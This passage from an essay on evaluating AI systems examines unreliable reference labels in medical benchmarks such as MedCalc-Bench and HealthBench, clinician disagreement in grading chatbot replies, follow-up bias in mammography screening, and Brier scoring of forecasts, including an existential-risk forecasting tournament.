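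Whether the number is five or eight matters little, because 30 patients are too few to distinguish the models' performance from the doctors'. The 95% confidence interval for the doctors runs from .28 to .67. The worst model, GPT-5 Nano, had a kappa of .40 with an interval from .15 to .63, so even it might be as good as the average doctor. The result does make it unlikely that the better models were far worse than a typical doctor from this group at this task.

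This doesn't show that the models were as good as a good doctor. The pooled figure includes one doctor who barely agreed with the reference, and the best doctor's kappa of .93 was far above any model's. Similar overall scores can also hide different mistakes, as with the chest X-rays on which Gemini 3 seemed to equal the radiologists. Six of the eleven models confused the lowest category with the highest, which none of the eight doctors did. Ten of the models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it, which could leave patients without treatment they need.

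Parity is also less impressive when a spreadsheet does better than both sides. The models read the patients' notes almost perfectly and made most of their errors in the calculation. When the researchers put each model's extracted numbers through the formula themselves, the models' kappas on the 20 SCORE2 patients rose from .15–.61 to .85–.90. The study tested the models without the formula or a calculator, and newer models have since replaced all eleven, so the gap is weak evidence of what an AI system with a calculator can do now.

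The reference answers are correct applications of a guideline to invented patients. These patients have no real outcomes, so the study can't show whether the doctors or the models are better at predicting heart attacks.

### When the answer can be computed

Labels can be unreliable even when a formula determines the answer, as MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculations, shows. Each question gives a patient's notes and asks for one of 55 scores, such as kidney function or the risk of a stroke. Language models and computer scripts, not experts, produced the original answer key. GPT-3.5 matched notes to questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and the scripts did the arithmetic.

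*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* describes an audit of a clinical benchmark's 1,047 test questions. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out each answer from the notes without access to the original label, and at least four usually had to agree before the researchers accepted a new one. This produced new labels for 887 questions, 220 of which differed from the original by more than 5%. Another 66 questions couldn't be answered from the notes. The researchers conclude that at least 27% of the original labels are probably wrong or impossible to compute.

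Three physicians then worked through 50 of these 286 suspect questions, one physician per question. They agreed with 74% of the new labels and 20% of the originals. The 20% applies only to questions the audit had flagged, not to the whole benchmark, but it suggests that "at least 27%" is slightly too strong. If a fifth of the original labels were right across all 286 flagged questions, about 22% of the test set would be mislabelled. However, the true figure could easily be above 27%, because the audit could not settle 160 questions and would miss any mistake that Gemini shared with the original key.

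In one mistake, GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in a patient's notes. In another, a script counted one part of a coma score twice. Another was a question that required a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low. In other cases more than one answer is defensible, because the notes cover several weeks and the question doesn't specify which day to use, or because guidelines have changed. For example, 70 mg of methadone a day is equivalent to 840 mg of morphine under the older American guideline and 329 mg under the current one.

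These errors had a large effect on scores. Four leading models from February 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones, though some of that gain could come from mistakes the models share with Gemini. The original labels were also worse for training. A small model trained on the new labels got 51.9% of the physician-checked questions right, compared with 38.4% for an identical model trained on the originals.

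Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the computer code behind the scores. In one score, a misspelt variable name gave every patient with liver disease zero points for it. Measuring consistency would not reveal this, because the code makes the same mistake every time. After Krohn-Grimberghe corrected the code and gave the models the formulas, GPT-5.2 still failed 58 questions that a weaker model had also missed. Krohn-Grimberghe blamed the reference answer or the scoring for 19 of these and the model for 29, and couldn't decide on the other ten. GPT-5.2 helped with that assessment, so the assessment may favour the model.

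### Biopsy, follow-up and outcomes

Most diagnoses have no formula, so a better standard has to come from what doctors later learn about the patient. For a mammogram, the obvious check is a biopsy. Pathologists disagree about atypia but nearly always recognise invasive cancer. The needle can miss the tumour, so doctors compare the biopsy with the image. In *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy*, biopsy and image truly conflicted in 13 of 766 cases (1.7%).

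A more serious problem is that doctors only take biopsies from women whose mammograms someone found suspicious. Everyone else is recorded as healthy without being checked. Suppose that 80 women in a screening programme have cancer. Radiologists find 60 of the cancers. An AI system finds 66, of which the radiologists found 54 and missed 12. Doctors take biopsies only from the women the radiologists flagged. Over the next two years, 15 of the 20 cancers that the radiologists missed cause symptoms and are diagnosed, including 9 that the AI system had found.

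| Ground truth | Known cancers | Radiologists find | AI system finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy only | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Biopsy and two years of follow-up | 75 | 80% | 84% |
| Every cancer | 80 | 75% | 82.5% |

If the labels come from biopsies alone, the radiologists appear perfect and all 12 of the AI system's extra finds count as false alarms. Adding follow-up ranks the two correctly but still overstates how well both perform.

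A Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, used follow-up in this way. Two radiologists read each mammogram in one group, and radiologists with AI support read them in the other. The researchers counted both the cancers found at screening and those diagnosed between screenings, known as interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of these cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

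The trial compares whole groups of women, so its result doesn't depend on a panel's opinion of each mammogram. The share of cancers caught at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, mainly because screening found more cancers. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, screening found about 74, and about 26 appeared before the next screening (interval cancers). The published percentages imply that the corresponding figures in the AI group were about 95 and 23. Screening therefore found about 21 more cancers, but there were only about three fewer interval cancers. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, the share caught at screening would still have risen to 78%.

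Some of the other 18 or so cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped the women. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. As *Lost in digitization* explains, an overdiagnosed abnormality does meet the definition of the disease, so it is not a false alarm. A biopsy will confirm it, and it will count as a success in a score based on biopsies. Follow-up can't reveal overdiagnosis in an individual patient either, because doctors treat the cancer and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can only estimate it by comparing groups over many years. If AI support mainly finds cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer of them at later screenings, but if it mainly adds harmless ones, the difference between the groups will remain.

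Follow-up can also miss a slow tumour that doesn't appear within two years, and it can include interval cancers that no reader could have seen because they started growing after the mammogram. Nor can it settle categories defined only by how tissue looks under the microscope, such as atypia. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 specialists reviewed ten difficult biopsies that might have shown atypia. All ten women later had more tissue removed, which was benign, and their mammograms were normal at the first annual check. These results don't prove that the original samples contained no atypia, because the biopsy could have removed all of it.

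The natural way to check a prediction of heart disease risk is to see whether the patient has a heart attack or stroke, but treatment can change that outcome. If a model correctly puts someone at very high risk, and the doctor prescribes drugs that prevent the heart attack, the prediction looks wrong. One patient's outcome is also very weak evidence of whether a predicted ten-year risk of 8% was accurate. Evaluators would need to follow a large group of such patients for ten years, check whether about 8% of them had a heart attack or stroke, and account for the treatment they received.

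Psychiatrists can't check a diagnosis against anything as clear as a heart attack. The DSM-5 field trials list several possible checks, including whether patients with the same diagnosis have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatment or have relatives with the same disorder. These checks apply to the diagnosis as a category, so they can support the idea that major depression is a real disorder without showing which of two psychiatrists was right about a particular patient.

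## Clinicians grading AI answers

Developers have built several large tests on clinicians' grades of chatbot advice, even though such a grade, unlike a diagnosis, may not describe any fact about the patient. Clinicians agree well in one of these tests and poorly in most of the others.

### How HealthBench uses physicians

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the AI system has to answer. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points, as in PanCanBench. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

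Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began, and −8 for suggesting a painkiller and rest. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 10/15, or 67%. If it adds "and tell the paramedics when the pain began", one physician may count this as asking and score the answer at 100%, while another may not and score it at 67%.

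Physicians can't grade every answer from every new model, so a language model normally decides which criteria an answer meets. To check that model, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions for a large sample of answers, marking each criterion as "met" or "not met". They used 34 standard criteria, such as whether the answer asks for missing details or refers the user to emergency care when necessary.

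Borgohain and Mariathas used these 60,896 decisions from 186 physicians to study why physicians disagree. They counted one answer judged on one criterion as a case, and physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about .37 because they chose "met" 77% of the time.

### Strict physicians, hard criteria and everything else

Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variation in the labels into three parts.

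| Source of variation | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians say "met" more often than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else |

The first share is small, which implies that a typical physician's rate of "met" labels is only about 7 percentage points above or below the average. Seven physicians were unusually erratic or unlike the others, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points. Replacing strict graders would therefore barely reduce disagreement. Two physicians with the same overall rate can still differ on which answers deserve a "met", so they aren't interchangeable.

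Borgohain and Mariathas overstate how much physicians disagree by treating the whole remainder as pattern noise and occasion noise. Their model has no term for the individual answer, so the remainder also includes real differences in quality between answers. If one answer mentions an ambulance and another doesn't, the labels differ even when every physician agrees on both.

The published rates allow a rough correction. For yes-or-no labels from two graders, the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which they disagree, or $0.225/2 \approx 0.11$. The total variance is about $0.77 \times 0.23 \approx 0.18$, so disagreement accounts for a little over 60% of the variation in the labels. Of the 81.8 points in the remainder, about 60 come from disagreement and about 20 from differences between answers that physicians recognise in the same way.

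The 2.4% is the share of variation that comes from the graders' strictness, so it should be low. It is also easy to confuse with a measure of agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas compare it with an intraclass correlation of .43 between clinicians in MedHELM, another medical test, and call the latter "substantially higher". But the .43 is the share of variation that comes from the answers, so it should be high.

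Almost nothing predicted which cases would divide physicians. The criterion being graded explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. No two medical specialties differed reliably. A program that used features such as answer length and the criterion's wording told a disputed case from an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Programs that used numerical summaries of the full text did no better than guessing. A developer who wants to know which answers are contentious will probably have to pay a second person to grade all of them.

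### Missing information

The most useful exception concerns information the user left out. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had already agreed on the kind of uncertainty in the conversation.

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
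| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Physicians disagreed no more than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. One plausible reason is that they can all know the evidence is unsettled and agree that a good answer should say so. If the user hasn't mentioned being pregnant or taking other drugs, however, each grader has to guess. A second set of tags shows the same pattern, with physicians splitting on 35.3% of the cases with too little context and 25.8% of those with enough.

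Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect modest because the categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. It looks larger to someone designing a test. If cases with missing information had the same disagreement rate as cases with no uncertainty, the rate across all 8,526 cases would fall from 19.2% to about 13.3%, or by nearly a third.

That estimate assumes that the missing information causes the extra disagreement, but nobody added the missing details and asked physicians to grade again. The comparison also doesn't adjust for differences in the grading criteria. Physicians may have judged incomplete conversations on harder criteria, such as whether the answer asked for the right details. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement of any group in the data, at 30%. An inexpensive experiment could test the assumption by giving half the graders a version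 of each conversation with the missing details added.

Having exactly two graders in 94% of cases limits the whole analysis. Nearly every disagreement is a 1–1 tie with no majority label, and agreement between two physicians is weak evidence that a case is clear. If 30% of all physicians would mark a criterion as "not met", a random pair would still agree 58% of the time.

The other limitation is that no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that momentary inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the remainder, because pathologists reproduced their own diagnoses of atypia only 53% of the time. This estimate is little more than a guess, since reading a slide near a diagnostic boundary is very different from checking whether an answer mentions a symptom.

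### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Stable differences between graders are much easier to see in the mental health study, where the graders also explained their scores. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded 360 replies from four chatbots. The researchers invented the users' messages, on topics ranging from attention problems to suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which chatbot had written it.

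The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's scores was .087 for boundaries, .161 for the likelihood of harm, .204 for empathy and .295 for active listening, the highest of the eight qualities. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the correlation for active listening to only .556.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different idea of what a reply is for.

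| Psychiatrist | Main concern | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the reply could hurt someone | 4.19 |
| B | Whether the user will keep talking and seek help | 3.76 |
| C | Whether the reply allows for the user's culture and circumstances | 3.64 |

These views explain some of the scores well. Psychiatrist A passed a reply on boundaries if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a high grade only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and few replies did. On boundaries, C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4.

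The explanation fits the harm scores less well. Jafari and colleagues write that C gave the highest scores on both harm scales, averaging 4.73 and 4.78, and therefore saw the replies as the most dangerous. But they also write that 5 was the best score on every scale. If 5 meant "most harmful", C rated the typical reply from a leading chatbot as close to maximally harmful, which is hard to believe. If 5 meant "least harmful", C was the most lenient of the three on harm, and so was not consistently strict.

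It would also mean nearly all the replies were close to the top of the harm scales, so the intraclass correlations for harm may be low partly because the replies differed so little. The boundaries scores are better evidence of real disagreement, because the psychiatrists used different parts of that scale for identical text.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest where the stakes were highest. The psychiatrists' scores were on average 0.60 points from their mean for replies about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale, and the two categories are near opposite ends of a list of ten. Contrary to the paper's abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed very slightly more about replies on hallucinations than about those on suicidal thoughts.

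The study had one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so it can't separate the effect of a school of thought from one person's habits. As with HealthBench, nobody graded the same reply twice. Missing information probably contributed to the disagreement too. Psychiatrist B said that graders have to imagine who will receive the reply, and "I might imagine a different person than you do."

### A suicide-risk test with high agreement

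In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested a benchmark called VERA-MH and reported a Krippendorff's alpha of .77 among six clinicians, compared with a pooled alpha of .15 in the psychiatrist study. The higher figure suggests that clinicians' philosophies do not make agreement about suicide impossible.

The clinicians read 90 conversations between a chatbot and a language model playing users whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot noticed a possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI. They rated each dimension as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant".

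Clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, and the most serious problem they ticked determined the rating, not their overall impression. For example, if a user seemed at risk and the chatbot never asked directly about suicidal thoughts or safety, the rating for that dimension was "high potential for harm", even if its replies were kind.

All three clinicians agreed on 75% of the ratings, and two out of three agreed on nearly all the rest. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common pair of ratings was "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which made up 28% of the disagreements. This is a side effect of the form, because a clinician who overlooks one crisis number, or thinks a vague question was direct enough, can move a conversation from the best rating to the worst.

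### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect agreement.

| | Psychiatrist study | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A single reply | A conversation of up to 20 turns |
| Task | Score eight broad qualities from 1 to 5 | Tick specific items that determine one of four ratings |
| Graders | Three psychiatrists chosen for their different backgrounds | Six clinicians from one company |
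| Training | One 90-minute session | Training and practice, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Pooled alpha | .15 | .77 |

The way agreement was calculated explains part of the gap. Bentley and colleagues calculated alpha over all five dimensions together, so clinicians can appear to agree about the chatbot when they only share expectations about which ratings are common on each dimension. Suppose two clinicians, without reading anything, say "best practice" 95% of the time on one dimension and "high potential for harm" 95% of the time on another. Their kappa is 0 on each dimension but .81 for both together. The ratings in VERA-MH did differ sharply by dimension, with "high potential for harm" making up over half of the ratings for asking about risk and under 2% for noticing it. Agreement within single dimensions varied and was less certain, so .77 is probably generous.

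But the raw figures show that most of the gap is real. Any two clinicians in VERA-MH gave the same rating about 83% of the time, while Psychiatrists A and C, admittedly the pair furthest apart, did so 33% of the time.

The material probably also raised agreement. Graders learn more about the user from a long conversation than from a single message, and they can see how the user reacts. The VERA-MH conversations also varied widely in quality, which tends to raise alpha. Each of the three main ratings made up between 24% and 34% of the total.

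The graders' shared employer, Spring Health, may have contributed more to their agreement than their training did. All six worked there, as did most of the researchers, and colleagues may have learned the same approach to suicide risk. The psychiatrist study, by contrast, recruited people with different specialties and theoretical backgrounds. The feedback during the VERA-MH study didn't raise agreement, which was .81 after the first 30 conversations and .77 after all 90, although it may have kept the graders' ratings from diverging.

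Specific items, the most obvious explanation, can't be sufficient on their own. HealthBench's physicians also answered yes-or-no questions about specific criteria, and their kappa was only about .37. Borgohain and Mariathas found slightly more disagreement on criteria with evaluative wording, such as "appropriate", but wording and length together explained about 1% of the variation. Researchers could measure how much the form contributes by giving it to the three psychiatrists, or by giving the eight broad scales to the clinicians at Spring Health.

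### Better judgement or more uniform judgement?

The VERA-MH form settles the question that divided psychiatrists A and C. When a chatbot doesn't tell the user that it is an AI, the rating is "suboptimal but low potential for harm". With this form, A and C would probably give the same rating, because they would only have to check whether the chatbot said it was an AI. C would still think the omission is serious, but would be applying a decision that the form's developers had already made.

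This has advantages because the rule is public and the developers took comments on the benchmark from clinicians, researchers and people who have experienced suicidal thoughts. Averaging A's and C's scores would also set a standard for disclosure, but nobody would have chosen it. Jafari and colleagues make much the same complaint and recommend that graders declare their clinical approach before they start.

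A rubric can also improve judgement if its items are valid. Goldberg's formulas diagnosed patients better than the clinicians they were modelled on because they applied the same weights every time, and a checklist could similarly stop a tired clinician from forgetting to look for a crisis number. But Goldberg could compare both the formulas and the clinicians with independent diagnoses, whereas Bentley and colleagues compared clinicians with one another. Their conversations had no outcomes because the users were language models, and the clinicians rated the way these users communicated as only "somewhat realistic". The study therefore shows that trained people can apply the form in the same way, but not that a chatbot with a better rating prevents more deaths.

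Researchers could test the form by applying it to real conversations and checking whether better-rated chatbots more often led users to contact a crisis line or a doctor. The test would miss some of what matters, but if the ratings predicted nothing, the form would have to change even if clinicians agreed closely when using it.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* argues that specialists should compare two answers using their own judgement instead of a fixed rubric, because a rubric presupposes what makes an answer good. In the study, 149 physicians compared answers this way for questions from their own specialties. When two physicians compared the same pair of answers, they agreed between 74% and 77% of the time, depending on which quality they were judging.

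That figure counts two ratings as agreeing if they are within one point on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", so "about equal" agrees with "A is somewhat better". Two people who picked at random from the three middle options would agree 78% of the time. The weighted kappas are more informative. They were .23 to .38 for accuracy, usefulness, sources and completeness, and .09 for ease of verification. Working without a rubric may have let the physicians use more of their expertise, but their agreement was still low.

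### Low agreement and clear rankings

Two other physician-graded tests from 2026 had similarly low agreement, and both still found large differences between the systems they compared.

For *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026), Vishwanath and colleagues collected 100 questions that clinicians had asked a chatbot at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. Twelve physicians graded answers from six AI systems on a scale from 1 to 4, with three physicians per answer. The published *Peer Review File* shows that the researchers added this stage only after a referee objected that their first version relied on a language model to grade answers.

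*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Pairs of family physicians graded advice from five AI models and from local doctors on eleven qualities, each on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | NYU Langone questions | Kenyan cases | OpenEvidence questions |
|---|---|---|---|
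| Graders | 12 physicians | 6 family physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method | Scores from 1 to 4 | Scores from 1 to 5 | Choice between two answers |
| Agreement | Alpha of .10 to .20 | Weighted kappa of −.10 to .55 | Weighted kappa of .09 to .38 |

In their reply to the referees, Vishwanath and colleagues defended the low alphas by pointing out that 89% to 95% of scores were within one point of each other. They also reduced the scores to "acceptable" and "unacceptable", which gave much higher figures of .55 to .83. Some of this improvement may come from the formula, a version of kappa that always sets chance agreement at 50%. The figures correspond to raw agreement of about 78% to 92%. If the graders called 85% of answers acceptable, ordinary kappa would be about .12 at the lower end of that range and .67 at the upper.

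The choice of agreement statistic can reverse a conclusion. In *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions* (2023), six evaluators scored the clinical reasoning of two models. Their agreement was much higher for ChatGPT (.62) than for GPT-4 (.23) when measured by Krippendorff's alpha, but higher for GPT-4 (.92) than for ChatGPT (.76) when measured by AC2, a relative of Gwet's AC1. GPT-4's scores were nearly all close to 5, which lowers alpha but not AC2.

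Despite the low alphas at NYU Langone, all twelve physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two specialist clinical tools. Averages are far more reliable than single grades, so the scores can separate the systems even though they would make very poor reference answers for individual questions. Each system received 300 scores on each quality. If a typical score is 0.7 points from its system's average, and the scores are roughly independent, the average has a standard error of 0.04. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.62 and OpenEvidence 3.24, a gap far too large to be due to careless grading.

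Averaging doesn't remove a preference the graders share, though. In Kenya, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 for following guidelines, and the doctors only 2.86. But the doctors' answers had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may have guessed which answers came from models, and that the tasks weren't equivalent. The doctors were advising a nurse whose competence they could assume, while the models were told to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. The doctors' low scores for leaving out critical information may partly reflect this difference.

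Two studies produced clear but contradictory rankings, so a clear ranking alone doesn't establish which system is better. At NYU Langone, the general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence. In the comparison by 149 physicians, OpenEvidence beat newer versions of two of those models, and the same version of Gemini, on all five qualities. Both studies hid the systems' names, and both differences are too large to be chance. According to JMIR, OpenEvidence has asked for the NYU Langone study to be retracted, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the study's methods. OpenEvidence itself ran the survey for the other study, and only about 1% of the physicians it contacted completed the survey.

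In each study, clinicians had originally put the questions to the same kind of tool that won. The NYU Langone questions had been put to a GPT chatbot and the others to OpenEvidence, and people may ask the two different things. When the 149 physicians judged answers to HealthBench questions, which came from neither source, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy (the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost) shrank from 25 to 14 percentage points. The studies also used different scoring methods and model versions, so the source of the questions is only one possible explanation for the contradiction. Having both panels grade answers to both sets of questions would show how much of it comes from the physicians and how much from the questions.

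## Forecasting, where the truth comes late or never

Most forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, unlike a chatbot's advice to an invented patient. If an AI system puts the chance of an interest rate rise in March at 30%, everyone will know by April whether rates went up. Forecasters call this the question's resolution. It removes the need for expert labels, because an evaluator can score both the AI system and the experts against the outcome.

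### The Brier score

The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, take the forecast probability $f$, subtract the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square the result. Then average over all $N$ questions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores .25.

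Suppose the true chance of an event is 30%. An AI system says 30% and a panel of experts says 50%.

| | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score | Squared distance from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system (30%) | .49 | .09 | .21 | .04 |
| Expert panel (50%) | .25 | .25 | .25 | 0 |

The AI system's forecast is the best anyone could make. But an evaluator who uses the panel's 50% as the reference answer gives it a penalty of .04, the same amount by which it beats the panel when both are scored against outcomes. A second system that repeated the panel's 50% would get a perfect score.

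In general, if the true chance is $p$, a forecast of $f$ has an expected score of

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for misjudging the chance. It is zero only when $f = p$, so forecasters can expect to score best by reporting what they believe.

Outcomes are a fair but noisy standard. The event happens three times in ten, and the AI system then looks worse than the panel. On questions like this one, its lead averages .04 with a standard deviation of .18, so it takes about 84 questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, in the newsletter Telling the Future, similarly reports from experience that it takes around 100 questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and that the project that first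 identified superforecasters needed nine months to do it.

### Calibration

A forecaster can be well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, without being useful. In this invented example, three people forecast rain for the same 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Days with rain | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% every day | 30 of 100 | .210 |
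| B | 60% on 40 days | 24 of 40 | .150 |
| | 10% on the other 60 | 6 of 60 | |
| C | 80% on the same 40 days | 24 of 40 | .166 |
| | 10% on the other 60 | 6 of 60 | |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B can tell wet days from dry ones. C can do this as well as B but is overconfident. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts along these lines, a result that *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to analyse AI forecasts. For C, the parts are

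$$\underbrace{.21}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{.06}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{.016}_{\text{miscalibration}} = .166.$$

(Murphy called the middle part "resolution", which has nothing to do with a question resolving.)

The uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If 5% of the events happen, someone who says 5% every time scores .0475, much better than B, without knowing anything about the individual events. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model with the base rate as well as with other models. It tests them on 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket.

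### Which experts forecast well

Wright and colleagues found good calibration in studies of horse racing, bridge, interest rates and especially weather forecasting. Clinical psychologists and maize judges did badly. Weather forecasters routinely put probabilities on their forecasts, with statistical model output to consult, and they soon find out what the weather was.

A political analyst's warning may lead a government to prevent a crisis, which makes a good forecast look like a mistake. The same happens when treatment prevents a predicted heart attack. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because they can't change the weather.

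Even with ideal feedback, forecasters can predict only so far into the future. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected the best-known evidence on political forecasts. Over roughly two decades, he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, then waited to see what happened. Many questions had three possible answers, such as rise, fall or stay about the same. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the experts did about as well as they would have by giving all three answers the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extrapolate recent trends. Specialists had little or no advantage over well-informed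 outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory to everything.

Unlike the weather forecasters, the political experts seldom faced the same question twice, and the answers often came years later, by which time an expert could easily find a reason for having been almost right. Later tournaments, funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, asked large numbers of precise questions that resolved fairly soon, and scored everyone. These conditions revealed real skill. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

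*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, notes that subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own field. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) mention in *Reciprocal Scoring* that crowds of talented amateurs beat public health professionals on many short-term questions about COVID-19. The comparison is a little unfair, since superforecasters earn the title through past accuracy and professionals get their jobs for other reasons. It is still relevant to anyone recruiting a panel, and it favours choosing people by their forecasting record.

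### Questions that don't settle themselves

Some questions resolve too late to be useful. A forecast about 2100 can't be scored in time to help anyone choose between AI systems this decade, or for the forecasters to learn from the result.

"What if" questions may never resolve, because only one of the possibilities comes true. Suppose a government wants to know whether a mask mandate would reduce deaths in a pandemic. It could ask for forecasts of deaths with and without a mandate, then score whichever forecast applies. Karger and colleagues explain that the difference between the two forecasts isn't the effect of the mandate, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an outbreak is bad.

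Some invented numbers show how misleading the difference can be. A severe wave, which would kill 400,000 people without a mandate, and a mild one, which would kill 200,000, are equally likely. A mandate would prevent 10% of the deaths in either case. The government will impose one in 90% of severe waves and 10% of mild ones. A perfect forecaster then predicts

$$0.9 \times 360{,}000 + 0.1 \times 180{,}000 = 342{,}000$$

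deaths if there is a mandate, and

$$0.1 \times 400{,}000 + 0.9 \times 200{,}000 = 220{,}000$$

if there isn't. Both forecasts are right, and someone who reads them as cause and effect will conclude that masks kill 122,000 people.

A randomised experiment can answer some "what if" questions. For others, researchers can use an artificial world. Astral Codex Ten's November 2026 essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This gives "what if" questions a ground truth, though skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to pandemics.

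Ambiguous wording can make a question hard to resolve even when the event is close. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the organisers annulled 30 of the 327 questions in an early 2026 tournament for AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. Human forecasters had also answered 100 of the questions, and the organisers dropped one of those because an ambiguity prevented a clear resolution. Dropping a few questions does little harm if they resemble the rest, but if they tend to be about messy events, the test will favour forecasters who are good at predicting events with clear outcomes.

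A question writer can avoid ambiguity by naming a judge. One question in a 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The question will probably resolve cleanly, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's opinion rather than the technology itself, and he could be wrong or decline to comment.

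### Long-range questions and the persuasion tournament

Wright and colleagues say that if a question resolves in the far future, an analyst can only check that the expert's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. For example, an expert who gives nuclear war a 5% chance by 2050 can't coherently give it 3% by 2100. This check can catch some errors, but coherent probabilities can still all be wrong. In two of their own studies, Wright and colleagues found no relationship between how coherent people's probabilities were and how well calibrated they were.

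Another idea is to let people with opposing views argue until they agree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the tournament brought together experts on threats to humanity and superforecasters with good short-term records. The 169 participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, they still disagreed widely. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

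The tournament also asked short-term questions, partly to see whether the more accurate forecasters would favour one side. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows some results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The figures in the first four rows are the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

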